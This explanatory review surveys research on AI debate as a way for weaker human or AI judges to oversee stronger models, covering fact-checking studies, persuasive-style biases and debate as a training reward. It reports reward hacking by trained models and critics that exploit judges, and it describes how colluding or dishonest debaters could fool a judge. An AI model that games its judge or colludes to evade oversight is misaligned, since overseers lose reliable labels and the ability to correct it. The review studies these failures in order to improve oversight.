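When judges can't see the text being debated, debaters can easily help them, because every accurate quotation tells them something new. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found signs that this information matters more than the argument. After they trained AI debaters to win, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate. But when two systems argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, judges were right 77% of the time, close to the result for debate. Either the debaters' rebuttals were poor or the judges gained little from reading them.

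### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary fact-checking in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 and treated experts' labels, which were based on scientific articles, as correct. They chose 68 of 650 candidates as judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. A judge called a claim true or false, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, then judged the claim again. The debaters and consultant could cite reference sources and take questions from the judge. The consultant argued for the true answer about half the time.

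| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The 15.2 and 4.7 points are debate's leads over consultancy, though the researchers' summary describes them as improvements for the two groups. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in each group. About half of the lead among mainstream judges arose because consultancy made them less accurate, and the lead among sceptics was small enough to be due to chance.

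Sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges at the start, so a person's general view of the pandemic did not predict well how accurately they judged particular claims. For example, someone who strongly believes in masks might wrongly reject one of the claims, that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

Consultancy is also easier for debate to beat when the consultant has an even chance of being assigned the true or the false side. The researchers' breakdown of the results implies that judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. Si and colleagues found a similar gap in accuracy between cases where ChatGPT's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. If judges had kept responding this way, a consultant that took the true side more than about 70% of the time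 would have produced more accurate labels than debate did. The case for debate is therefore strongest when a developer cannot trust the AI to choose the right side.

Judges' confidence was more informative after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, while someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25. The consultancy judges would therefore have misled a developer who weighted labels by confidence.

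### Judges who start from a false belief

Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. They recruited people so that about half held a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

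The human experiments produced 507 judgments. Each participant chose between two statements, saw one debate or consultancy, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who had three turns of up to 100 words each. Some participants then discussed the question with other people or with two AI systems. The researchers also calculated how groups would have voted.

| Procedure | Right at first | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
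|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the judges started below 50%, which can easily happen when half of them are chosen for holding a false belief. Guessing at random after the debate would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points on average. The final figure is consistent with 53 right answers out of 92, which is not clearly better than guessing. The result was more encouraging when the researchers added the people who judged a debate before discussing it with others. In this larger sample,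 61.3% of judgments were right after the debate.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the headline suggests. Only debate produced a significant gain, but the two final scores differ by just 9 points, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size.

Carro and colleagues' data do not support their suggestion that the benefit also carries over to related questions. People did not do detectably better than chance on the related question (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons). The researchers point out that the final score was almost the same as for ordinary debate, but the uncertainty in that comparison runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the result is compatible with both full transfer and none.

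Weighted voting, which gives more weight to confident judges, reached the highest accuracy in the study, at 65.3%. Discussion with other people did not improve accuracy. The researchers formed the voting groups from judgments they already had, so the 65.3% does not independently confirm the benefit of debate. Combining votes could account for the result, since three independent judges who were each right 61.3% of the time would reach a correct majority 67% of the time.

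A developer might get more accurate verdicts by keeping only the confident ones. Judges who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time. But only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold, and the discarded ones were probably about harder claims.

### AI judges and juries

Carro and colleagues then replaced the human judges with AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% before the debate to 90% after it. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Three other commercial models hardly changed. All five commercial models were more accurate before the debate than people were after it, probably because their training data contained the facts. For these statements, a developer would have got better labels by asking one of the commercial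 models directly. Human judges would be needed for claims on which no model's own answer can be trusted.

The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic and put them on juries. This test is less natural than the human one, because a model that keeps its assigned belief may be following instructions rather than resisting persuasion. Juries of Claude Sonnet 4 copies tended to conform. When three copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges who were right but in the minority often gave up their answer, even though they were more confident than minority judges who were wrong.

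Juries that combined different models and personas did better, and in those with seven members, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers varied the models and personas together, so it is unclear which helped. Expanding juries from three members to seven made no reliable difference.

### How an argument sounds

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hearing an opponent keeps judges from being swayed by a persuasive style. AI systems debated which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a common bias, such as by making them longer or more technical. They did this equally often for the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect.

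The rewriting shifted the verdicts of 369 judges 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The judges had to read every turn and earned a bonus for naming the culprit, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the shift.

The figure may overstate the problem. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way. The longer arguments also contained an extra reason, so some judges may have responded to content. Only one side in each debate used the persuasive style. Two trained debaters would probably both learn it, so some of its effect might cancel out.

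### Debate as a training reward

Training gives debaters many thousands of chances to discover what the judge gets wrong, so a procedure that helps the judge in a single debate could still fail when used as a reward. Recent training experiments use AI judges because people would be far too slow.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI system in place of the human raters, and reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's errors. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and a weaker Gemini model judged it. In the debate version, the model also acted as a critic and argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts. If six accepted the solution, the model received a reward of 0.75 as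 solver and 0.25 as critic. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer who has no correct answers cannot see when accuracy peaks and so cannot tell when to stop training. Slower training may account for some of the stability, though, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only about half of each batch to train the model to write solutions.

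The results also depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, won almost every debate, and ruined the training. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

Kenton and colleagues also tried a setup closer to an ordinary preference pair, in which the judge chose the better of two solutions. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than it learned to exploit a judge shown only one solution.

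In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that, after training, a developer would keep only the model's first answer from the debate. They accept that the critic may lie, like a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They also warn that debate gives accurate verdicts only if both sides try their hardest to win, because two colluding systems could fool the judge.

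Wells and colleagues found a critic that exploited the judge more openly. They trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems with a much weaker Llama model as the judge. The share of correct solutions rose, and by more than when the judge had no critic. But the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, because the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. A stronger judge's accuracy fell more slowly. The researchers ran each kind of training only once.

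A simple model shows how solutions can improve while verdicts get worse. Suppose the judge accepts an answer unless the critic's objection is persuasive. Let *e* be the chance that the critic exposes a real flaw in a wrong answer and the judge recognises it. Let *b* be the chance that a baseless objection persuades the judge. Using J, Rad and colleagues' measure of label quality:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − b) − (1 − e)(1 − b) = e(1 − b)

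The table assumes that *e* is 0.7.

| Baseless objections persuade the judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 90% | 27% | 0.63 |
| 80% of the time | 20% | 6% | 0.14 |
| 80% of the time for right answers, 20% for wrong ones | 20% | 24% | −0.04 |

In the second row, the judge rejects most right answers but rejects wrong ones even more often, so training slowly improves the answers. This resembles what Wells and colleagues observed. The third row is the dangerous case, and it could arise if true answers were more surprising than false ones, because baseless objections to them would then be more convincing.

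### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic exposes real flaws. They paired five strong AI debaters with weaker AI judges on 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, and gave the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer. To make the comparison fair, they let the consultant defend its own answer instead of an assigned one, and let the critic agree with an answer it assessed as correct.

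Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs right and wrong answers equally, and made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections as if they were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and concludes that the judge must be above a certain level of ability for debate to help.

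Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, which fits Arnesen and colleagues' earlier finding that rebuttals added little.

The evidence is less clear on whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a model write as many as 20 solutions to each of ten coding questions and kept the one the judge liked best. Choosing solutions this way lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone but not when a critic took part. Selecting the best critiques as well added little. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that was not trained alongside the model was no better than having no critic.

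### Errors that judges share

A better critic cannot fix an error that the judge makes every time. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues showed in a 2026 paper, cited by Carro and colleagues, that systematic errors by judges could allow dishonest debaters to win. A debater could gain an advantage by steering the argument towards questions that judges reliably get wrong. Voudouris and colleagues suggested varied juries as a partial remedy, and the results for mixed AI juries give this idea some early support.

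*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes changing the rules of the debate instead. If people answer 98% of questions correctly, but nobody knows which 2% they get wrong, the debater attacking an answer could overrule the human judge on up to 2% of questions. The defender would win only if their argument held up no matter which judgments the attacker overruled, so no answer could win by relying on a few human mistakes.

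It is unclear which questions the 2% refers to. If it means all the questions people ask, so few concern Marie Curie that the attacker could overrule every human judgment about her and defeat a true answer. A commenter on the post raised a similar objection. If it means the questions that come up in debates, trained debaters may have picked them because people get them wrong, and the real error rate could be far above 2%. Another commenter asked how anyone could measure the rate without knowing the right answers. The reply was that teams with more time and expertise could answer some of the questions again, which is the same kind of careful audit that ordinary labels need.

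### Debate or evidence alone

None of the experiments with human judges described here compared a debate with the same evidence presented without the arguments. The closest comparisons come from the research on AI assistants, where Jain and colleagues found that selected quotations helped raters and opposing arguments did not. The two sides in that work did not answer each other, but this may not matter much, since rebuttals seem to add little. The most likely explanation for most of debate's benefit is that judges see evidence for both answers.

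A developer can provide that in less time by having an AI system search for the best quotations on each side and show them without any advocacy. This would also remove most of the style that swayed the judges of the detective stories. The sessions run by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes per claim, more than four times as long as Google DeepMind's raters spent on a sentence.

Debate's main advantage over a neutral search is that the opponent has a reason to look for what an answer leaves out. If a user asked whether Curie shared her Nobel Prizes, and the model replied only that she was the sole winner in 1911, an opponent trying to defeat the reply would mention the physics prize she shared in 1903.

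### Disputed claims that debate could settle

None of these studies tested debate on claims that professional fact-checkers had disagreed about, but the way debate works suggests where it would help. It should suit claims that a single document can disprove, such as that someone was the first or only person to do something. It could resolve disagreements between fact-checkers who judged a claim at different times, such as whether the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine, because a debater could present the later evidence. An opponent might also discover that several fact-checkers had relied on the same faulty statistic.

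Few of the differences between Snopes and PolitiFact were of this kind. Far more arose because the sites had focused on different things. In a debate about whether Congress had given itself a 21% pay rise, both sides might quickly accept that members' office budgets had grown. The judge would still have to decide whether that made the claim partly true. A developer could tell judges in advance how to treat such cases, but the verdict would then follow from the instructions, and the debate would add little.

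Debate also produces a winner when the evidence does not justify one. If one debater argues that Shakespeare visited Italy and the other that he never did, the judge has to reward one of them, although no surviving record settles the question. Forecasts of next year's interest rates raise the same problem. The judge could declare a draw when neither side has proved its case. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some preliminary runs and found that debate then did no better than training without a critic. But their mathematics problems all had definite answers, so a draw was never the right verdict, whereas it would be for the Shakespeare question.
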